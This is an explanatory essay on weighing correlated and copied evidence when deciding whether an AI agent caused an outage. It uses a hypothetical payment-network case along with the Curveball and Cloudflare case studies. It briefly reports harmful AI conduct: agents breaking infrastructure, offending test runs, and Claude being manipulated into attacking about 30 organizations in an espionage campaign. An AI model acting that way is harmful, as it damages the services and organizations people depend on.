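| What the investigator knows or assumes | Joint ratio | Chance of direct causation |
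|---|---|---|
| Only the separate probabilities | 0.53 or more | 3% to 100% |
| Also, all three signals occur together at least as often as if they were independent | 2.2 to 28 | 10% to 59% |
| The separate probabilities, and how often C and T each occur with R | 2.7 to 24 | 12% to 56% |
| Also, after a release, C and T occur together at least as often as if they were independent | 3.2 to 5.3 | 14% to 22% |
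| C and T are independent after a release | 4.3 | 18% |

In the third row, for example, releases precede 40% of the failures that no agent caused. After those releases, C appears 75% of the time and T 30% of the time, so both appear at least 5% and at most 30% of the time. All three signals therefore precede between 2% and 12% of all failures that no agent caused. The same calculation for direct causation gives 32% to 48%. Dividing 32% by 12% and 48% by 2% gives the range of 2.7 to 24.

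The fourth row is probably the most useful, because it narrows the answer to between 14% and 22% without requiring anyone to know how strongly C and T are related after a release. It assumes only that neither makes the other less likely, which is reasonable if a more impressive launch brings both more headlines and more users.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* also lists copulas among the tools for modeling AI risk. A copula is a function that combines separate distributions into a joint distribution with a chosen pattern of dependence. In the payment case, using a copula would give a single value within these bounds, but the extra precision would come entirely from the choice of copula.

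### Averaging ratios as e-values

Some statisticians prefer a guarantee against false alarms to a posterior. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) uses a quantity called an e-value, which is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. In the payment case, the null hypothesis is that no agent caused the failure. At most 5% of such failures can then have an e-value of 20 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 1. In general, when the null hypothesis is true, an e-value of c or more occurs at most 1/c of the time.

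A likelihood ratio meets this condition if the null hypothesis fixes the probability of every outcome. T's ratio is 4 when the traffic appears and 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47, when it doesn't. If no agent was to blame, these outcomes have probabilities 0.15 and 0.85, so the average ratio is 0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × (0.40/0.85) = 1. The average is 1 for any such signal, because multiplying each ratio by the probability in its denominator leaves the probabilities in the numerators, which add up to 1.

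Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain e-values as bets in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. Suppose someone who doubts that an agent was involved sells a $1 ticket on T that pays $4 if the traffic appears and 47 cents if it doesn't. If the seller is right about the cause, they break even on average. They also sell similar tickets on R and C.

A buyer who splits $1 equally between the three tickets gets (2 + 1.9 + 4)/3, or about $2.60. Each third of a dollar was a fair bet, so the whole purchase was fair too, however closely the signals are related. The average of several e-values is therefore always an e-value.

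A buyer who instead puts all the winnings from each ticket into the next ends up with $15.10, the naive product. This bet would be fair if the signals were independent, but here they aren't. After a release, C has a 75% chance of appearing even if no agent was involved, but the seller priced the ticket as if the chance were 36%. A $1 ticket on C is therefore worth $1.54 on average after a release. Over all failures that no agent caused, the naive product averages 1.97, almost twice the maximum of 1 for an e-value. It reaches 15.1 in 9% of these failures, while an e-value could reach it in at most 6.6%.

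The seller can fix this by setting a new price for each ticket after seeing the earlier results. C then pays $1.07 per dollar if it appears after a release, and T pays $2. A buyer who reinvests everything gets 2 × 1.07 × 2, or about $4.27, which is the correct joint ratio. Vovk and Wang show that multiplying is valid for such sequential e-values as well as for independent ones. Setting the new prices requires the same conditional probabilities as the Bayesian network.

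The average of 2.6 needs none of them, but it is the joint likelihood ratio for an odd hypothesis, not for direct causation. Under that hypothesis, only one of the three signals, chosen at random, responds to the agent directly, and the other two follow from that signal as they would in any other failure. Multiplying the prior odds by 2.6 to get a probability of 12% for direct causation is therefore unjustified.

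The guarantee also depends on the null hypothesis being fully specified. Ramdas and Wang note that a ratio against a mixture of several possibilities usually isn't an e-value for each of them. T's ratio of 4 assumes a particular mix of indirect involvement and no AI role. If every failure involved AI indirectly, T would appear 39% of the time, and its ratio would average 1.85. For the guarantee to hold under both explanations, the investigator has to divide by the larger of T's probabilities under the two. This lowers T's ratio to 1.5 and the average of the three ratios to 1.8.

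Ramdas and Wang prove that no method beats a weighted average if it has to work under every kind of dependence. The investigator can give more weight to T, for example, if they choose the weights before seeing the signals. But an average can't exceed its largest member, so R, C and T can't produce more than 4. Adding ten more signals with C's ratio would lower the average from 2.6 to 2.1. An investigator who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm needs an e-value of 20, and averaging weak signals can't produce one, however many there are.

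### Calibration on past cases

Forensic scientists often combine dependent evidence by using past cases with known answers to learn how much weight to give each piece, so they don't have to work out the dependence in advance. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to judge whether the same person wrote two texts.

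They used two blog posts from each of 2,287 authors. Seven systems scored how similar a pair of posts was, using features such as pairs of characters, punctuation and the outputs of language models. The scores were correlated, so multiplying them would have counted some similarities more than once. Instead, Ghatpande and colleagues used logistic regression, which fits this formula:

log of combined ratio = α + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₙsₙ

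Each s is one system's score. Fitting the combined ratios to pairs of posts whose authorship is known gives α and the weights β. If the scores are already correct log ratios and independent, α is 0 and every β is 1, so the formula reduces to naive multiplication. The shrinking formula is also a special case, with the same β for every signal, but that β comes from an assumed correlation instead of from data.

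Ghatpande and colleagues measured the results with a score that is 0 for perfect ratios and 1 for useless ones. The best single system scored 0.388, and the best combination, of five systems, scored 0.325. Adding the other two systems worsened the score slightly, to 0.329. Even the best combination sometimes erred badly, as when it gave a ratio of about 65 in favor of a single author for a pair of posts by different people.

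For payment failures, the obstacle is the lack of confirmed cases. The 5% prior implies about 1.3 cases a year across 50 countries, so collecting 30 would take 23 years, and the agents in the early cases would have little in common with those in the later ones.

Break-ins during security tests are a poor substitute, because those tests had little in common with routine work at a bank. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) says that calibration data have to reflect the conditions of the case, and that experts should explain and justify their choice of data in the report. An investigator who used these incidents would have trouble justifying that choice.

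Even with enough cases, the simple formula would fit this problem poorly. It gives T one fixed weight, but in the payment case T multiplies the ratio by 3.5 after a release and by 28 without one. To capture this, the formula would need another weight for R and T together, and estimating that weight would take more cases.

The operator can at least check whether the denominators are roughly right by comparing the stipulated 40%, 36% and 15% with the corresponding rates in past failures known to have ordinary causes.

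### Invented numbers

A skeptic could say that all these conditional probabilities are invented, and that putting them in a table only makes guesses look like measurements. Nobody has observed how often agent-like traffic follows a release when an agent is about to break a payment network. The skeptic would find it more honest to multiply the three ratios and admit that the result is rough.

But anyone who naively multiplies the ratios is also choosing conditional probabilities, without examining them. They are assuming that C appears before 36% of failures that no agent caused, whether or not there was a release, and that T appears before 15% of them, whatever else has happened. These numbers are just as invented as the 75% and 30% in the payment case, and they are less plausible, because developers publish test results on launch day.

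An investigator who leaves out the numbers and says only that the signals "add up" is still assuming something about how much they overlap. Lazic lists basic requirements for any consistent way of comparing explanations, such as not counting the same evidence more than once and reaching the same answer regardless of the order in which it is considered. Drawing on a result by the physicist Richard Cox, Lazic argues that any method that meets these requirements is equivalent to using probabilities.

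Rough estimates of the dependence can also be useful. In Renooij's random models with two pieces of evidence, a simple measure of how strongly the pieces influenced each other had a correlation of 0.92 with the error from ignoring that influence. The correlation fell to 0.58 with four pieces that all depended on one another. Renooij suggests that rough guesses at the numbers are enough to indicate the measure's value.

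The skeptic is right that "18%" alone sounds more certain than it is, so we should vary the guesses behind it. Suppose that, when no agent is to blame, the chance of C after a release could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and the chance of T after a release anywhere from 20% to 45%. The chance of direct causation then ranges from 11% to 30%, which is wide but still well below the 44% from naive multiplication.

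## Several reports that come from one source

So far, the investigator has known whether monitors saw agent-like traffic (T) before the payment network stopped. Most people would have to rely on news reports about the traffic. If three outlets report it, each may have spoken to a different engineer, or two may have copied the third.

Counting copies of a report as separate evidence is a different error from multiplying the likelihood ratios of correlated signals as if they were independent. A model release, a reported jump in capability and unusual traffic are three observations, and each could add evidence even though a release makes the other two more likely. When several outlets copy one report of the unusual traffic, the copies add no evidence. An analyst has to use conditional probabilities for correlated signals, but only has to find copies and leave them out.

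### A model of copying

Suppose that an outlet that investigates will report unusual traffic 80% of the time if the traffic occurred and 20% of the time if it didn't. One such report has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the claim that the traffic occurred. (T's ratio for direct AI causation is also 4, but that is a coincidence.)

Each later outlet copies the first with probability c and otherwise checks for itself. A copy agrees with the first report whether or not the claim is true. The ratio for a second agreeing report is therefore

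[c + 0.8(1 − c)] / [c + 0.2(1 − c)]

| Chance of copying (c) | Ratio for a second agreeing report | Ratio for three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

Even a little copying weakens the evidence from repeated reports. With the copying rate c at 0.1, the chance that two later outlets both repeat a false claim doubles from 4% to 8%, while the chance that both repeat a true one rises only from 64% to 67%. With c at 0.5, it takes more than three additional reports to provide as much evidence as one independent check.

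*Data Fusion* (2015), a paper about merging databases that contradict each other, uses a similar model. It also assumes that copying between one pair of sources is independent of copying between any other pair. That is doubtful for news, because on a day when the operator isn't talking to reporters, all of them are more likely to copy.

Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that every later outlet copied and a 50% chance that every one of them checked. Three agreeing reports then have a ratio of 6.3 instead of 9, and eleven have a ratio of only 4.4. If ten later outlets had all checked, there is an 89% chance that at least one would have failed to confirm the claim even if it were true, so complete agreement suggests that they copied.

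The reports are also only indirect evidence of what caused the failure. In the payment case, T precedes 60% of agent-caused failures and 15% of others. An outlet that investigates will therefore report unusual traffic before 56% of agent-caused failures (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 29% of others, a ratio of 1.9. The table shows the same calculation for three reports, assuming that the cause affects them only through the traffic.

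| Three reports of unusual traffic | Ratio for the traffic | Ratio for direct causation | Probability of direct causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 64 | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later outlets copy half the time | 9 | 2.6 | 12% |
| Later outlets always copy | 4 | 1.9 | 9% |

The probability cannot exceed 17%, however many reports there are, because 17% is the result when the traffic is certain. Treating three copies as separate sightings of T would give 77%, as in the earlier example of counting T three times.

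### Tracing reports to the first observer

To find c, or to avoid needing it, the investigator can trace the provenance of each report, which is the chain through which it reached us:

1. Follow each report's citations back to the person or instrument that first observed the traffic.
2. Mark which reports contain a new observation and which only repeat one.
3. Check whether apparently separate observers used the same logs, sensors or unnamed source.
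4. Count each observation once, however many reports mention it.

Suppose that six reports of unusual traffic appear on the day the payments stop.

| Report | Origin of the claim | New observation? |
|---|---|---|
| News agency story | An engineer who read the network's logs | Yes |
| First newspaper | The news agency story, reprinted | No |
| Second newspaper | The news agency story, reworded | No |
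| Television report | An unnamed person who has seen the logs | Perhaps |
| Security company's blog | The company's own sensors | Yes |
| Newsletter | The security company's blog | No |

Treating all six reports as independent gives a ratio of 4⁶, or 4,096. Only the engineer and the security company definitely made observations, so the ratio without the television report is 4², or 16. If there is a 50% chance that the unnamed person is the same engineer, the television report raises the ratio by a factor of 1.5, to 24.

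The calculation changes if the security company's sensors produced the logs that the engineer read. The two reports would then be two readings of one record. A second reading still helps, because the first reader may have made a mistake, but it can't correct an error in the record itself.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give an example in *The problem of dependency* using weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time. Two friends, Alex and Jessie, each pass on a forecast but may misreport it. Alex's prediction of a storm raises its probability from 50% to 68%. If Jessie then predicts a storm from a separate forecast, the probability rises to 82%. If both friends heard the same forecast, it rises to 76%, and reports from more people who heard that forecast could not raise it above 80%.

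Pilditch and colleagues distinguish this kind of shared evidence from two other kinds of dependence. Observers may confer, or they may share a background that gives them the same weaknesses, as when two security companies have separate sensors but use the same detection software. All three kinds can produce the same agreement between reports, so the investigator has to ask how each observer reached a conclusion.

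*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) measured the overconfidence that results from treating reports on the same document as independent, using AI agents that read synthetic documents. With one report on a document, the calculated range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, treated as independent, the range was far too narrow and contained the true value only 26% of the time. The agents also tended to misread in the same way, with a correlation of 0.72 between their errors. Spreading the same number of reports over 16 documents removed the overconfidence.

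Tracing is hardest when someone has already combined the reports. In another example from Pilditch and colleagues, we hear only from Danny, who has spoken to Alex and Jessie. How much we should trust Danny depends on whether Danny allowed for the shared forecast. We can't get that number from a Bayesian network and would have to supply it ourselves. An article that cites "several sources" poses the same problem. The investigator should ask for the separate accounts instead of guessing how well the reporter combined them.

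### Recognizing copies and duplicates

Outlets don't always say where a story came from, but similar text can reveal it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They labeled 150 of the linked pairs: 52 were copies of a news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material, 8 reproduced the same press release, and 1 was an article that another outlet had republished. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

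The true share of copies is probably higher, because the sample left out many articles that could have matched the ones in it. The method also depends on wording. It found 92% of the reprints that the researchers had lightly edited, but none of the 200 articles that they had rewritten using language models.

Similar wording can't establish whether reports came from one source, because two engineers who see the same thing may describe it in the same words. In Bara's experiment, changing how reports were worded shifted a program's estimate of the number of sources by 1.4 on average, while changing the true number fourfold shifted it by only 0.04.

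*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) shows that agreement on a false value is much stronger evidence of copying than agreement on a true one. Suppose two stories misspell the engineer's name in the same way, and a reporter working alone has a 1% chance of making that error. Two independent reporters would both make it 0.01% of the time. If one outlet takes half of its details from the other, both stories would contain the error about 0.5% of the time. The shared misspelling is therefore about 50 times as likely with copying as without it. A correct detail that 90% of reporters would include is only 1.06 times as likely to appear in both stories.

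Drug-safety databases use similar reasoning, because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same bad reaction. Software for the World Health Organization's global database compares pairs of records on details such as age, sex, date, drug and reaction. A match raises the pair's score, especially if the matching value is rare, and a mismatch lowers it. Suppose two records of the same reaction share a date 90% of the time, while unrelated records do so one time in 365. A matching date then has a likelihood ratio of about 330 in favor of a duplicate.

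Those details can also depend on each other. After a vaccination day at a school, many records may contain the same age, date and vaccine but describe different children. Multiplying the ratios for the three details as if they were independent would wrongly merge those records.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, has one entry for each incident, and editors attach news articles about the incident to that entry. Anyone estimating a prior should count incidents rather than articles, because the number of articles mostly reflects press attention. The number of incidents also depends on what is treated as a single incident. Anthropic's July review found six offending test runs involving three organizations, which could reasonably be counted as one incident, three or six.

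### Silence, denials and corrections

In the copying model, an outlet that contradicts the first report must have checked, because a copy always agrees. A denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, however common copying is. When c is 0.5, one denial outweighs three later reports that agree, because the denial divides the odds by 4 and the three reports together multiply them by only 1.5³, or about 3.4.

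Silence is weaker evidence because the outlet may never have looked. Suppose outlets publish a story only if they confirm the traffic. If we know that an outlet investigated, its silence also has a ratio of 1/4. If there is a 50% chance it investigated, the ratio is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. At 10%, the ratio is about 0.94, which is almost no evidence. Silence from a newspaper with a reporter inside the operator's headquarters is therefore stronger evidence than silence from a sports website.

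People often miss this sort of evidence. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) describes experiments in which some participants corrected fully for information withheld from them. Many others formed exactly the beliefs they would have held if that information didn't exist.

A correction affects every copy of the original report. If the news agency withdraws its story because the engineer misread the logs, the combined ratio for three reports that were all copies falls from 4 to 1. With c at 0.5, the combined ratio falls from 9 to 2.25. It stays above 1 because the later outlets may have checked for themselves. An independent confirmation keeps its full ratio of 4. The investigator can make these adjustments only with a record of which reports depended on which.

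### Curveball

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies' case that Iraq had biological weapons depended mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile plants. That service passed on his information but would not let the Americans question him directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him.

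In October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment stated that Iraq had biological weapons and attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, the sources were three people who had each provided one report. In May 2002, the Pentagon service had issued a notice that one of the three was a fabricator. But it never recalled that person's report, and analysts began using it again in July. Another of the three recanted in October 2003.

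Curveball's reports contained new details, so they weren't copies, but they all depended on his honesty, which limited their combined weight as evidence. Suppose there was a 20% chance that he would tell the same story whether or not it was true. The chance of getting his reports if the plants didn't exist was then at least 20%, so their joint likelihood ratio was at most 1/0.2, or 5. That limit would be the same for one report or 100. The detail and technical accuracy of his account impressed analysts, but a chemical engineer could have invented a plausible design.

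Many officials didn't know how much depended on Curveball. In the autumn of 2002, the head of a CIA division heard that Curveball might be a fabricator, but assumed that other reporting supported the case and so didn't think this was very important. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the same four sources in a speech to the United Nations in February 2003, and nobody told him about the fabrication notice.

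Analysts also explained away the evidence against the story. UN inspectors had searched Iraq for years without finding mobile plants, and the CIA treated this in a memorandum as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. If the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding plants that existed, their failure should have halved the odds that the plants existed. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers used. Analysts speculated that the wall was temporary and that Iraq had built it to deceive them.

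After the invasion, Coalition forces found two trailers that the CIA thought were probably mobile weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs and identified parts that resembled those he had described earlier. Only his own identification seemed to connect his reports to this physical evidence. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programs, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. It found no evidence of mobile biological weapons plants. The CIA formally declared Curveball's reporting a fabrication in May 2004.

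### One fault, many complaints

Even after tracing every report to a separate observer, an investigator may overcount, because one fault can affect many people in different ways.

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email and office services began to fail. Over the next 60 hours, people submitted more than 7.7 million complaints about them to Downdetector, a website that collects reports of service problems. Complaints about Google's Gmail also rose to more than 40 times their normal level. The likely reason, according to Kehoe (2026) in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, is that messages to Outlook users bounced and the senders assumed that their own email service had failed.

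Each sender complained after seeing a message bounce, not by copying another complaint, but most of them probably blamed the wrong company. An investigator who counted affected services would think that Outlook and Gmail had both failed on the same day. If each had a failure that large once every 200 days, independently of the other, both would fail on the same day only about once in 110 years, so the coincidence would look like an attack. But bounced messages make a rise in Gmail complaints almost certain after a large Outlook failure, so the rise adds almost no evidence of a second fault.

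Another kind of measurement can help separate these explanations. Kehoe's company, Ookla, runs Downdetector and also measures how long data takes to travel across networks. Those times didn't change during the worst of the outage, which suggests that the wider internet was working.

If a payment network stopped, customers of ten banks might all complain that their own bank was down. Someone who suspects AI could mistake this for an agent attacking ten banks. The investigator should first check whether the banks use the same network and, if they do, count the complaints as one failure.

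### Whether people discount dependent reports

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C and A with D. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the other three estimates from the averages.

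In one task, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. The second group saw overlapping estimates of 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those counts computer A's estimate of 12 several times and gives 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the group with separate estimates and 9.1 in the group with overlapping ones. Across 188 participants, the two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks.

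Enke and Zimmermann also scored each participant on a scale from 0 (fully accounted for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it). In the basic version of the experiment, the median score was 0.68 with overlapping numbers and 0.05 with separate ones, according to their online appendix. Most people scored near 0 or near 1. Tripling the payments made participants spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the error.

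With only two computers and one average, the error disappeared. Adding more messages based on the same two computers brought it back, raising the average score by 0.34. The necessary calculation was the same in both cases, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. The score fell by 0.25 when participants alternated between overlapping and separate estimates and the instructions told them to watch for the difference. People can often correct for a shared source once they notice it, but more reports make it harder to notice.

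People can also be too suspicious of dependence. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, told 200 Americans about a plane crash that had a 50% chance of being sabotage. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, had examined the site, and each had a 20% error rate when working alone. In one scenario, Bailey had accidentally seen Campbell's report before writing her own, and in the other she hadn't. At each stage, participants judged which scenario gave more support for sabotage.

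The correct answer depends on how Campbell's report affects Bailey. Pilditch and colleagues give an example in which a correct report from Campbell halves Bailey's error rate to 10% and an incorrect one doubles it to 40%. The probability of sabotage is then as follows.

| Reports seen | Bailey had seen Campbell's report | Bailey had not seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage | 84% | 80% |
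| Both report sabotage | 90% | 94% |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell reports none | 60% | 50% |

Independence helps only when the experts agree. When they disagree, Bailey's report counts for more if she had seen Campbell's and rejected it. When only Bailey's report is available, it is more useful if it includes some of what Campbell found.

Participants tended to prefer independence even in those two cases. Pilditch and colleagues asked each participant how Campbell's report would change Bailey's error rate and used the answers to work out which scenario that participant should have chosen. With only Bailey's report available, 34% chose correctly, about the rate expected from random guessing among the three answers. The figure was 36% when the experts disagreed and 46% when they agreed.

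An investigator could make the same mistake with news reports by ignoring an outlet's account just because the outlet had read the agency's story. If the outlet read that story and then published a different account, it may have had good reason to.

### Language models on the same task

The best AI models can calculate a probability from several reports when told how the reports depend on each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was 65% reliable, and the instructions stated how closely the errors in reports from the same source were linked. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a probability within 0.001 of the exact answer in nearly every case.

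Smaller models did worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source, counting three perfect copies as 2.9 independent reports instead of 1. GPT-6 Luna gave such reports too little weight and stayed too close to the prior.

In the same test, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports with no correlation, 1.7 with a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 with a correlation of 0.6, and 1 with perfect correlation. The earlier bell-curve formula gives 1.9 and 1.4 for the two middle cases, so it works fairly well for yes-or-no reports too.

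"Count each source once" is therefore too strict when a source's reports contain separate observations. Shao and colleagues told models to count each source once and use only its earliest report. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, which raised the average squared error of their probabilities from almost zero to 0.044. The same instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were copies. For the payment network, two observations by one engineer on different days may deserve more weight than one, but two articles about the same observation deserve no more weight than one article.

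Models account for dependence between reports less reliably when they aren't told how to calculate it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, varied whether reports came from independent evidence and measured how often 13 models changed their choice between two conflicting claims. Choices shifted by 70 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 55 for Claude Opus 4.7, but by less than one point for GPT-6 Sol, which instead followed whichever source had the better record of accuracy.

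Metales and colleagues tested older models on false claims about invented people, so the models had to rely on the reports. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
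| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The copies made Llama 3.2 and phi4 much more likely to accept a claim, and the note made little difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely, perhaps too completely, since it had accepted the claim 64% of the time when given a single report without the note. Removing detected copies from the input worked better for the weaker models. In tests where the researchers inserted claims into real articles, this cut phi4's acceptance of copied lies from about 60% to 9% and its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points.

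A model can recognize that two reports share a source and still give the second too much weight. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 medical papers, some of which described the same clinical trial. In each of three sets of papers, the model identified the independent study in all ten direct tests. But when it weighed the evidence, it gave too much weight to the second paper from the same trial in all five attempts. In later sets, telling the model to group papers by study before weighing them cut this error from four attempts in five to none. An investigator who uses a model to assess reports of a payment outage could tell it to group them by original observer before weighing them.

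## Two attributions whose answer became known

The payment outage is hypothetical, so nobody can check the 18% estimate against the truth. Two real cases allow a limited check, because people started from suggestive coincidences and later learned the cause. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers wrongly suspected an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face correctly suspected an AI agent, but nobody knew whose agent it was until OpenAI checked its own records.

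### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

The fullest account of the outage comes from Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the permissions on a database |
| 11:28 | Customers' websites show the first errors |
| 11:32 | Engineers start investigating, beginning with a storage service that has high traffic and many errors |
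| 13:05 | A workaround for two services reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that a configuration file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop producing new versions of the file and successfully test an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file goes out worldwide and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back |

The file lists the traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a bot. A database query builds a new version every five minutes by listing the columns of a table. The query didn't specify a database, so after the permission change it also found copies of those columns in a second one, and the file more than doubled in size. Cloudflare's traffic-handling software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200, and it crashed when the new file exceeded that limit.

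The permission change spread gradually through the database cluster. The query produced a bad file if it ran on a part that already had the change, and a good file otherwise. Each file quickly went out to the whole network, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Once every part of the cluster had the change, all the files were bad and the failure became steady.

These recoveries made the engineers think of an attack. Prince calls them very unusual for an internal error, which was a reasonable view of internal errors in general. But if good and bad files are alternating, we would expect recoveries. The engineers hadn't yet thought of that hypothesis, so the cycles seemed to be much stronger evidence of an attack than they were.

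The timing of the cycles could have helped. Suppose the network always switched between working and failing within 30 seconds after a new file went out, which happened every five minutes. An unrelated switch would fall in that window 10% of the time, so six in a row would have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, unless the attacker also worked on a five-minute schedule.

The second suspicious sign was that Cloudflare's status page went down, even though it ran entirely on other companies' systems. Some engineers thought an attacker might be targeting both Cloudflare and the page. Prince's account calls the page's failure a coincidence, and no attacker or shared equipment connected it to the outage. But the outage may still have caused it. In a Hacker News discussion, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025 post mortem* (2025), Prince wrote that the company didn't know why the page failed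 but suspected a surge of visitors, which the outage would have caused.

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on whether an outage can itself bring down the status page. Suppose the page fails on its own for one hour a year. The chance that this overlaps a three-hour outage is about 1 in 2,200. If attackers take down the page in a fifth of their attacks, its failure seems to favor an attack by about 440 to 1. But if worried visitors also bring the page down in a fifth of all large outages, whatever the cause, it fails in 36% of attacks and 20% of other outages, and the ratio falls to 1.8.

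The engineers also knew about recent denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic from many machines. In their internal chat, they worried about Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. SC Media's *Lesson from the Cloudflare outage* (2025), a column by the security executive Ted Miracco, describes a record-breaking attack that Cloudflare stopped in September and an Aisuru attack on Microsoft's cloud shortly before the outage. These attacks justify a higher prior, but large attacks were so common in 2025 that almost any outage would have followed one, so their timing adds little further evidence.

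Miracco had at first found the coincidences convincing. Information Security Buzz quoted Miracco as arguing that Aisuru's owners had caused the outage in revenge for Cloudflare removing their domains from its list of popular websites. Miracco already knew that the company blamed a configuration error, but thought it significant that a defensive file had grown large enough to crash the system. According to Prince, the file grew because the permission change made the query return extra columns, which did not require an attacker. By the time of the SC Media column, Miracco accepted the internal cause and advised readers not to jump to conclusions.

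The suspicion also delayed the repair. When a commenter on Hacker News asked why the repair took so long, the first reason Prince gave was that the team had thought it was an attack. After that, they had no ready way to put a good file into the distribution system, and they had to restart software on many machines.

A company like Cloudflare changes its systems constantly, so the permission change, made 23 minutes before the first errors, would have been weak evidence on its own. The case against it became strong because engineers could trace every step from the change to the crash, and because restoring the old file fixed the problem. A recovery would have meant little during the earlier cycles, when the network kept recovering anyway, but by the afternoon the failure was steady, and this recovery lasted.

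### What happened to the traffic signal

During the outage, Cloudflare told reporters it had seen a "spike in unusual traffic" to one of its services from 11:20 and didn't know the cause, Tom's Hardware reported. According to SecurityWeek's *Cloudflare Outage Not Caused by Cyberattack*, this led some people to suspect an attack. Many outlets carried the statement, but they were all repeating a single observation by Cloudflare.

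Prince later ruled out any malicious activity. The timeline shows elevated traffic only at the storage service the engineers looked at first. Software retrying failed requests could have caused that traffic, although Prince doesn't say so.

Cloudflare's spike shows how hard it can be to tell whether odd traffic started before a failure. Prince's timeline puts the first errors at 11:28, eight minutes after the spike. But elsewhere in the same account, he says the network began failing at 11:20, the same time as the spike.

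The fault also corrupted Cloudflare's measurements of bot traffic. The company was moving customers from an older version of its traffic-handling software to a newer one. The bad file produced error pages on the newer version. Websites on the older version kept working, but every request received a bot score of zero, which marked it as automated. Customers whose rules blocked bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors.

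A shop with such a rule would have seen all its customers flagged as bots within minutes. The same pattern would have appeared whatever had broken the detector, so its likelihood ratio for an AI cause is about 1, even though it looks like overwhelming evidence of agents. The shop could have spotted the problem by looking at the scores, because a real surge of agents adds low-scoring requests to the usual mixture and doesn't give every human visitor the same score as a bot.

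### The link to an espionage campaign

At least one news outlet, the Brazilian magazine Exame (2025), connected the outage to AI, noting that it came days after Anthropic had disclosed an espionage campaign. According to Anthropic, a group linked to the Chinese government had manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 organizations, and Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. Exame described the coincidence as one of both timing and technique, but didn't claim that AI had caused the outage. It published the article at 14:45 UTC, 15 minutes after Cloudflare's main fix.

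The campaign had taken place in September, so only its announcement was close to the outage. Spies also try to avoid notice, and crashing a large part of the web would attract it. If AI companies make one similarly alarming disclosure a month, the formula used earlier for model releases gives a 21% chance that an arbitrary day has one in the week before it. The likelihood ratio would then be at most 4.9, and it would reach that only if every AI-caused outage followed such a disclosure within a week.

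The outage also happened to fall close to two model releases. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 on November 12, six days earlier. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, the day of the outage, but hours after the errors began, so it can't count as a preceding release. Someone who compared only the dates would probably have counted it.

If we treat Anthropic's disclosure as a reported jump in capability and Cloudflare's spike as agent-like traffic, all three signals from the payment case were present. No AI agent was responsible. This was the more probable outcome under both methods, since the probability of direct AI causation was 44% by naive multiplication and 18% by the joint calculation. The result favors the joint calculation by only about 1.5 to 1, the ratio of the probabilities the two methods gave to no direct AI causation (0.82/0.56).

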